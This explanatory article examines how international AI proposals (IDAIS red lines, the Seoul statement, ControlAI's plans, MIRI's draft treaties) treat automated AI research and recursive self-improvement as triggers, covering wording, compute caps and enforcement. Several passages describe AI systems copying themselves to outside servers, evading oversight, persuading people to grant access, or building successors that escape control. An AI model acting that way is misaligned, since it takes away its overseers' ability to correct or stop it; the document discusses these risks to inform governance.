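# Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement as triggers in international AI proposals

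## What it means for AI to improve AI, and what a trigger is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Between 2023 and 2026, scientists, campaigners, strategists and drafters of model treaties proposed that states should forbid this process, or act at once when it begins. They disagreed about where it begins. Some set the threshold at self-improvement without human approval, others at any use of AI in AI research, others at research that AI runs from start to finish, and others at a certain speed of progress.

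Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that hurries to build such systems may lose control of them, which would endanger every other state. If the state keeps control, it may gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

### Making a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and the developer's computers adjust the weights after each batch to improve later predictions. The developer then trains the model on narrower material and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts scored tasks and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. During and after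 training, evaluations test what the model can do and how safely it behaves.

Most of a developer's research goes into making the next model better. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to filter the training text. Someone has to write the code for it and a test to show whether it helps. The team tries the filter on a small model first, because a full-sized run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea, and then checks whether the gain holds in larger models. If it does, the team uses the filter in the next big training run, which engineers watch for crashes and odd behaviour. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes much the same path from an idea to a core model, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

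The research institute Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), divided AI R&D into six categories, which OpenAI labels decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks across these categories and rated how much current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the work.

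AI is furthest along in the middle of the list. Agents, which are models that carry out many-step work with tools such as a code editor, write and debug much of the code at the leading developers. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company employee told a July 2025 workshop about using internal AI tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could build. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence of AI overseeing large training runs, but some evidence of progress at the ideas end of the list. In one experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts.

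The part of AI research that people still do is mostly choosing problems and judging results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of agents built on its model Claude an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged. OpenAI likewise wrote in September 2026 that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue,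 though it already had what it calls an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined tasks under human direction.

### From one brilliant machine to a laboratory of AIs

The idea that AI could improve AI is as old as the field. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to surpass people before long, and that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) that a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all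 the later ones, on principles nobody could foresee.

Good's argument assumes a machine that is better than everyone at everything, but the present-day version requires only an AI that matches a competent AI researcher, because a developer can run many copies of it at once, day and night, for as long as it has the computing power. Anthropic pictures an expanding "virtual lab" run by AI systems, while people move to oversight and checking. Such a system would be harder for outsiders to detect than Good's machine, because the sign would be a change in who does the work at a company that already uses AI everywhere, and the AIs might be unremarkable outside AI research. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on disagreed about how capable such an AI would be in other fields. Some thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most things,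 while others expected it to need costly new data for each new field.

### Assistance, full automation, recursion and explosion

Writers on automated AI research use terms loosely, which is much more harmful in a treaty than in an essay. Toner and colleagues, for example, use "automated AI R&D" to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research. A ban on automated research in that sense would stop programmers working on AI from using coding assistants.

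This section distinguishes four concepts. In AI-assisted research, AI does part of the work, but people still direct the research. In fully automated AI research, AI systems run the whole process, including choosing what to try. Recursive self-improvement is fully automated research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which successive improvements come faster and faster.

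A company can have AI-assisted research without fully automated research, and fully automated research without recursive self-improvement. If its engineers let AI write all the code but a committee of people picks the experiments, the research is only AI-assisted. Suppose the company then gives a team of AIs a budget of computing time and lets them choose their own projects, and they produce an image generator. That research is fully automated, but it isn't recursive, because an image generator cannot do research. Recursion starts when the AIs build a better AI researcher, which then builds a better one.

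Whether recursive self-improvement explodes depends on whether research speed grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Suppose the first successor takes twelve months to build, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If the easy ideas run out and each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, the successive waits are 12, 18 and 27 months, and the recursion slows down. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much work, the waits are 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and they keep shrinking. Each wait is the previous one multiplied by *d*/*s*, where *d* is the growth in difficulty and *s* is the growth in speed. Nobody knows this ratio for real AI research.

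The speed-up need not apply to the whole job either. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster: if a share *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 90% of research were automated and took no time at all, the total would still be only ten times faster, because people would do the last tenth at their old pace. Anthropic ran into a small case of this when its agents produced code faster than its staff could review it. The list of tasks may also grow, with researchers finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do each time it masters the old ones, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie. Progress could then be very fast with people still central to it.

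The workshop's participants disagreed about which of these patterns to expect, and they doubted that evidence would settle the question in advance. For example, models at the time were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. One camp saw this as a real limit, while the other blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. A rule that requires proof of an explosion may therefore take effect too late. A rule that applies only at full automation might also act too late. Epoch AI pointed out that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before then, because AI would already be giving human researchers a large boost.

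AI may take over AI research without a visible change on any single day. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming, then becomes more autonomous, and eventually makes its own discoveries.

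### Six questions about a trigger

A trigger is a defined condition that calls for a stated response. AI companies used triggers in their safety policies before anyone put them in a draft treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability, and the developer delays its work if they are not ready. The paper's main example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons rather than AI research, but it is unusually complete and covers all six questions one can ask about any trigger.

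| Question | Answer in the weapons-advice example |
|---|---|
| What does the trigger count? | An ability of the model |
| Where does the threshold lie? | Where the model's advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| What evidence shows it? | Tests of the model, from written questions to laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins |
| Who decides? | The developer, or a regulator if one enforces the commitment |
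| What follows? | The developer may not deploy or even store the model without strong protection against misuse and theft |
| What ends the response? | The protections are in place |

People already disagree about what a trigger for AI research should measure. It can be based on an ability (the model could do the research), an activity (the model is doing the research) or a rate (progress has sped up). In practice, one can occur without the others. A company may have a capable model but not use it for research, or it may automate nearly all of its research without progress accelerating.

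*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines separate thresholds for automation and speed. A developer has automated most of its research when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. AI agents reach the speed threshold when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper acknowledges that AI may never reach the speed threshold.

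Both definitions are more exact than most, but Clymer and colleagues describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They list safeguards that developers should have ready by the time the thresholds are crossed, such as theft protection and prompt disclosure to governments, but these are not binding. A threshold becomes a trigger only when someone is responsible for declaring that it has been crossed and that declaration creates a duty to act.

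Even for weapons advice, test results are hard to interpret. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because it had memorised similar questions. Most tests are also easier than the real task, so a failure is reassuring but a pass proves little. The Carnegie Endowment primer proposes a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near rather than when it is plainly there. For AI research, tests are scarcest for the abilities that matter most. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting a research strategy, the two kinds of work that AI would have to master last. Records of how a company uses its AI would be better evidence, but they are mostly proprietary and become available after the fact.

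Proposals tend to neglect how the response to a trigger should end. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the trigger is a model giving weapons advice, the lifting condition is easy to specify, since the developer can fix the model's safeguards and carry on. It is much less clear what a state would have to show before resuming automated research, because the danger lies partly in models that do not exist yet.

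### Red lines, activating events and bans in force from the start

A red line is a limit that no developer or state may cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use is something people do with a system, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a behaviour is something the system itself does. Self-improvement can be either, depending on whether an engineer ordered it. It appears under "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists. Field and colleagues used the term in a weaker sense, telling their interviewees that a red line is a limit which,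 if crossed, "should trigger a big response". Under that definition, crossing a red line may or may not break a rule.

An activating event brings an agreed duty into force, whether or not anyone is at fault. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME, signatories would carry on as before until AI came too close to escaping human control, and would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. National AI safety institutes would judge when AI had reached that point. Such a treaty is politically attractive because a government can sign it without believing that the danger is near, but it works only if someone notices the event in time and is willing to announce it.

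If a ban takes effect on signature, inspectors still have to catch violations, but nobody has to declare that a triggering event has occurred. Any disruption to research begins on the first day, and its extent depends on how the ban defines the prohibited research. A ban on fully automated research would stop little that developers have publicly described, while a ban on AI-assisted research would interrupt the daily work of every frontier developer.

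## Self-improvement without human approval in the scientists' statements

A red line can forbid research that nobody has approved, rather than forbidding a kind of research outright. The best-known such line comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with scientists from China and the West. At that first meeting, IDAIS (2023) called for mandatory registration of advanced models, outside audits and immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe AI, but none of these measures is specific to self-improvement.

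The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of five specific prohibitions, or red lines. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The red line on "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" rules out any AI system that would "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four cover seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these.

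The second sentence is important because it extends the provision to new AI systems. Present-day models rarely rewrite themselves, because their weights usually stay fixed after training. AI improves AI mainly by helping to build the next model. Without the extension, a developer could argue that the next model is a different system and that nothing has improved "itself".

### An ability or an act

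"Able to" describes what a system can do, even if it never does so. The drafters also used "able to" for cyberattacks, but in the line on power they wrote that no AI should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. They could have restricted actions in the self-improvement line too, but chose to restrict ability. The organisers understood it that way as well. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the proposal as a prohibition on developing systems that can autonomously replicate or improve.

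Taken literally, a ban on the ability is very strict, because a model that was good enough at AI research would violate it before running a single experiment, even if its developer was careful. The phrase about approval would also add little, since a model that can write and run training code has that ability whether or not anyone has approved its use.

The sentence makes more sense if "able" refers to what a system can do with the access it has. A model might have the skills of a good AI researcher but no login to the computing cluster, no money to rent chips and no means of copying its own weights. It could not improve itself until someone gave it access. On this reading, a developer complies by restricting the model's access, however skilled the model is. But nothing in the statement confirms this reading, and a regulator who read the words literally could reasonably demand more.

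A ban on the act alone would be easier to apply, because inspectors would only have to establish what the system did. But by the time they did, a copy might be running out of reach, or a successor might already exist.

### Approval and assistance

The natural reading of "approval and assistance" in the Beijing line is that people must both agree to the improvement and take part in it. The line would then ban fully automated AI research, even if a company authorised a team of AIs to run it, because nobody would be assisting. On a looser reading, the line forbids only self-improvement that has neither approval nor assistance, so fully automated research would only need somebody to authorise it.

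"Assistance" is hard to define even on the strict reading. Every AI depends on people to keep its chips powered and cooled, and if that counts as assistance, the requirement is always met. If assistance has to be intellectual, the drafters would need to specify how much. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, for example, people supplied the problem and the scoring rubric, and inspectors might disagree about whether that was assistance or just giving an order.

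People who repeat the line tend to drop the words that make it strict. In the introduction to their interview study, Field and colleagues quote it without "be able to" and "and assistance", although their interview script has the full wording. The shortened version is much weaker because it only forbids unapproved acts, and doesn't require that systems be unable to carry them out without human approval and assistance.

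The word "explicit" rules out tacit consent, so a company could not claim that it approved an experiment by failing to object. The statement doesn't specify who must approve (an engineer, a board or a regulator), what they approve (an experiment, a model or a whole research programme), how long the approval lasts or how much the approver has to understand. As written, it seems to allow a research director to explicitly approve a thousand experiments with one signature, without looking at any of them.

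Drafters could close the gap by requiring approval for each unit of work, such as each training run above a certain size or each new model before it joins the research. They could also require the approver to have read the results of the previous step. Such a rule would deliberately slow research, and the faster the AIs worked, the more it would set back a developer that followed it properly. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to "try to remove the humans" once people became the bottleneck. A company under that pressure might let approvers sign off without reading the results.

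### Why copying and improving share a line

The signatories did not explain why they put replication and improvement together, but the likely reason is that both can take an AI out of human control. A copy on somebody else's server keeps running when the operators switch off the original, and a much stronger successor may be able to resist them. The extension to new systems also makes the difference between the two one of degree, since a copy is a new system of similar ability and an improved version is one of greater ability.

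Pairing copying with improvement makes the line less clear, because the two need different evidence. An investigator can identify an exact copy of a model by comparing two files bit by bit. Improvement is a matter of degree and depends on the test, since a new version may be better at mathematics and worse at writing. A model might also be able to copy its weights to another machine but be bad at AI research, so a test for one ability is not a reliable measure of the other.

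Human approval is also a much better test of danger for copying than for improvement. Developers run many copies of a popular model at once, and their software starts more when demand rises. Copying becomes alarming when nobody has authorised it, as when a model sends its weights to an outside server. Improvement can be dangerous even with approval. A company may approve of its AIs designing their successors on its own computers and still lose control of the result or gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

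### Developers before a national authority

The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that they would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists set out how developers would do this. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require a frontier developer to satisfy "domestic authorities" that its systems, whether released or still in development, will stay within limits such as the Beijing red lines.

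The procedure starts with early-warning thresholds, capability levels that suggest a model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer submits a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

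This arrangement suits the regulation of self-improvement in one respect. Companies hold most of the evidence about how they do their research, and the Venice plan doesn't require the authority to obtain it and prove a violation. Instead, a developer has to wait until it can make its case.

The developer still needs to know what it must prove about an AI research agent. It could show that the agent lacks the skill to build a better model, that access controls would stop it from trying, or that a person approves every training run. Each of these would satisfy a different interpretation of the Beijing line, and authorities in two countries might accept different ones. The Venice signatories asked states to work towards recognising each other's frameworks, but they did not settle what the line means.

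The timing is a more serious weakness, because a check at release would miss the models most likely to be improving AI. The plan requires a safety case before deployment, but approval before further training is only an option that states "could" add. Developers do AI research internally, possibly with models they never release. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release.

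The Dialogues have since turned mainly to other dangers. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 concentrated on AI deception. Its signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, IDAIS reports. The word "actions" is closer to a ban on conduct than the Beijing statement's "able to". But at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

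The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its statement (Tsinghua AIR, 2026) does not mention self-improvement and describes loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI only as a risk further ahead. The scientists did propose a trigger for hacking ability. Governments and developers would set capability thresholds that require testing before release and, where warranted, a delay, and they would write these into a "legal compact". The Dialogues contain no comparable proposal for automated AI research.

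### How other groups changed the wording

Ten weeks after Beijing, ministers used similar language in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of one of its councils, including Russell, sets out criteria for good red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and its organisers gave a version of the self-improvement red line as an example. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed another version at the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their proposals.

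| Text | What it covers | Human involvement that makes it acceptable | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Copying, self-improvement, and creating systems of similar or greater ability | Explicit approval and assistance | Scientists' recommendation |
| AI Seoul Summit | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Explicit approval or permission | Ministers' recognition of a risk |
| World Economic Forum | Autonomous self-copying | None stated | Example, without endorsement |
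| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Replication and significant self-improvement | Explicit authorisation | Example, without endorsement |
| The Future Society | Real-time updating of a model's own weights | None stated | Idea with notable support, no full consensus |

The Seoul text is the only one of these that governments adopted. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed it, but China did not. The signatories recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, and they listed replication and adaptation without approval as one way a model could do this. Unlike the Beijing scientists, they named both the ability and the tendency to use it. They prohibited nothing, but planned to identify thresholds for severe risk with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before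 the next summit, in France.

The Seoul text does not clearly cover improvement either. In safety testing, "adaptation" usually means coping with new obstacles, such as finding another server after the operators close the first. An AI that rewrote its own code to survive might count as adapting, but a company that openly had AI design its next model would not be covered, because the ministers were describing ways to evade oversight.

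The council members at the World Economic Forum proposed that a red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. Their nine examples include a ban on self-replication but none on self-improvement. They gave no reason for the omission, but self-improvement does badly on all three criteria. It is hard to measure, most improvements to AI are harmless and welcome, and a rule that depends on approval will apply differently at different companies.

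The council distinguishes human uses of AI from AI behaviours, and defines an unacceptable behaviour as something an AI must not do even to satisfy a human request. The Beijing line does not cover self-improvement that people have approved and assisted, so this would fall under the rules for human uses. The council expected states to enforce those rules mainly with penalties after a violation, but a fine would do little about a successor that had already escaped control.

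The Global Call also covers self-improvement, but its condition is looser. Its example would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It drops the requirement of human assistance, so a company could authorise fully automated research and comply. The word "significantly" exempts trivial gains, though somebody would have to decide how large a gain is significant. Elsewhere, the Global Call's website describes the Beijing line as a restriction on AI that replicates or evolves "without human oversight". Oversight is a weaker condition than authorisation, since a person can watch an experiment without having approved it.

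Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a more technical line, an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. This would include "online learning", in which a model keeps learning while in use. The rule is fairly clear because an engineer can check whether a model's weights are changing. But it would miss most of what worried the participants. They listed companies' use of AI to automate internal research as a danger, and a model can help design its successor without changing its own weights.

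The participants acknowledged that any threshold will look arbitrary, because AI already helps to train and improve other AI and the process is continuous. They also warned that locks on computing power and money may fail if a capable model finds a backdoor or persuades a person to give it access. A model that persuaded someone would have a kind of human approval. The participants expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Any red line based on approval has this weakness if the approver is the company or state that stands to gain from the research.

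The participants' practical suggestions would mostly give regulators more information. Companies would disclose large AI workloads, and computing providers would keep logs. They also proposed that jumps in capability automatically trigger stricter limits, but left the thresholds to be set later.

### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to discuss these ideas and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found seven participants through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Field grouped the answers into themes, and the team used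 Anthropic's model Claude to classify each participant's position on the main questions.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power in whichever company or country automated AI research first.

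The figure of 20 out of 25 does not show that four-fifths of AI researchers hold this view. The sample was small, and many participants were included because they had worked on self-improving AI. Researchers with no interest in the subject may also have been more likely to decline. Academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, so a different mix of employers might have given a different result. One person did the thematic coding, without a second coder to check it.

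Participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea. The interview script included an optional question about a treaty barring AIs from autonomously copying or improving themselves, and the interviewers brought up the Beijing line where relevant. Even supporters of red lines saw problems. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is very hard to measure. The Beijing line and the Athens ban on changing weights are at opposite ends of this trade-off.

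Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce such a line. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The definition of self-improvement could also cover ordinary software. One interview example was compiler optimisation, in which a program automatically makes other code run faster, including the code that runs an AI.

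Another concern was timing, since a red line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. One company researcher thought that full automation might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have sacrificed progress for nothing. A former company researcher defended red lines, which ignore circumstances but are clear to everyone, as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

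Transparency was much more popular, and almost all participants favoured it in some form. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, more visibility into models that companies use only internally, and continued human oversight. Five clearly preferred such measures to fixed thresholds, and often said so before the interviewer had asked. Reporting would also supply evidence needed to enforce a red line, because without the company's records an inspector can hardly tell who approved an experiment. However, a company could report that its research was fully automated and still continue, because reporting creates no duty to stop.

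## Bans in force from the start in advocacy plans and draft treaties

Some campaigners and treaty drafters want bans to apply from the day a law or treaty takes effect. No signatory could then delay stopping by disputing the evidence, but the drafters still have to decide what to forbid. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, would forbid using AI to improve AI. A 2023 draft treaty would limit the computing power behind each new model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would restrict both computing power and research.

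Other campaigns target only the end product. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement does not define self-improvement. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants to pause the training of the most powerful general systems, whether people or AI design them. A company could automate all its research and still argue that it had complied with both demands because it had not yet produced a forbidden system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to work out what the signatories' prohibition would require in practice and conclude that it would have to cover much of the research that leads to superintelligence.

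### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is that AIs must not improve AIs. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, proposes that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that people did not write directly.

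Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director, explained the reason for the rule in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an October 2024 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute. He argued that any other limit on AI is of little use if AIs can produce better AIs that escape it. The rule therefore applies to every model, including those too small to need a licence, which ControlAI would require for training runs that use more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's policy brief for national governments, proposes a regulator that could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it.

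A ban on software that improves software would be too broad, so ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for systems that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. ChatGPT is a found system because training set its weights, while a chess program with hand-written rules is not. Miotti said the rule targets found systems that improve other found systems. People may still improve AI, and hand-written code may still optimise other hand-written code. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that a ban on self-improvement would also cover compilers, and this distinction addresses that concern.

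In the interview, Miotti said the clearest violation would be GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5. He said the rule allows software that transcribes a meeting of AI developers and does not cover AI that helps to design chips. The interviewer, Gus Docker, also asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti described a spectrum on which the danger grows as people delegate more of the work, but did not say whether this case would be a violation. He said that companies should have protocols against full self-improvement and that courts could settle the edge cases.

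That example is no longer an edge case. AI agents already write a lot of code at the leading developers, so a rule that leaves courts to decide whether coding help is allowed makes the legality of the industry's everyday work uncertain. "Considerably" is also a hard standard to follow when a company could lose its models by misjudging it. Depending on how cautious they were, lawyers would tell engineers either to switch off their coding assistants or to keep using them until somebody sued.

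Readers raised a version of this problem as soon as ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* on an online forum. One commenter thought the condition not worth including, because it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems excludes most harmless software. Another reader then asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI, since developers find the weights of systems such as ChatGPT by optimisation. It does cover nearly all useful AI. The definition narrows the software the rule covers, but every frontier model is still a found system, and the definition does not distinguish a model that fixes a typo from one that invents a training method.

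A literal reading of the rule would even cover the methods used to train the first popular chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second neural network to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. Both networks are found systems, and one improves the other. A model that filters another model's training text would also be covered. ControlAI presumably does not want to ban a scoring network that contributes no ideas, but exempting it would require a test based on how much of the thinking the AI does.

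ControlAI's documents are inconsistent on this point. The White House submission and the policy brief also list "autonomous self-improvement" among the capabilities a regulator should prohibit, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* names "automated AI research". A coding assistant directed by a programmer would break the rule against AIs improving AIs, but it is not autonomous, and its work is not automated research in the usual sense.

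ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no state gives up AI while its rivals continue.

### A cap on computing power

In November 2023, a year before *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty that takes a simpler approach. Its main provision is a global compute cap, which prohibits anyone from developing an AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The cap limits self-improvement only indirectly, because it applies to any system that takes too much computing power to train, whether people or AIs designed it.

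A cap is easier to check than a rule about who does the research. Inspectors can count chips and hours without deciding whether an engineer approved an experiment or how much of the code an AI wrote. The chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them in buildings that are hard to hide.

But if AIs discover how to train a better model with the same computing power, they can legally build it under a cap, and its successor too. Miotti acknowledged the general problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. He called computing power the best available proxy for a model's ability but warned against relying on it alone, and gave two examples. Developers made large gains without using more computing power when they adopted the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which changed how they divided a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text.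 OpenAI's o1 model gained ability by using more computing power to work out its answers, which a limit on training does not count.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposed a ceiling on computation that an international agency could lower to compensate for better algorithms, or raise once developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Systems below the ceiling but above a lower threshold would have to meet international standards.

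### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's two texts, both from 2025, combine a low cap with restrictions on research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues published their agreement later, in November. Under it, the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

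The main thresholds are the same in both. States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be free of oversight. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The ceiling is below the compute developers had already used for openly available models by 2025, and a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would start requiring a training licence.

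The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is any training after the first large run. All further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer could not take its best model and add another 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would count operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the total by switching to lower-precision numbers.

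Before starting a run in the middle band, a developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the computing power. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline or pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. The council could also vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above 10^24 FLOP.

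To stop developers from training in secret, both texts require any group of chips that is together more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters set the limit at twice the number that the book had called clearly safe, and they describe their figures as guesses that need further study.

Neither text needs a definition of self-improvement. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector would never have to show that a project was moving towards such a system, because any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption avoids an argument about intentions that no state could win, but it also treats a careless laboratory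 like a reckless one.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

If better algorithms and data make training *g* times more efficient every year, then *t* years after a treaty begins, a run at a fixed cap of *C* FLOP will achieve as much as a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP would have achieved at the start. The table shows the effect on the MIRI cap if *g* is 3, a value assumed for illustration.

| Years after the treaty begins | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth in the original methods | FLOP needed to match an original run of 10^24 |
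|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
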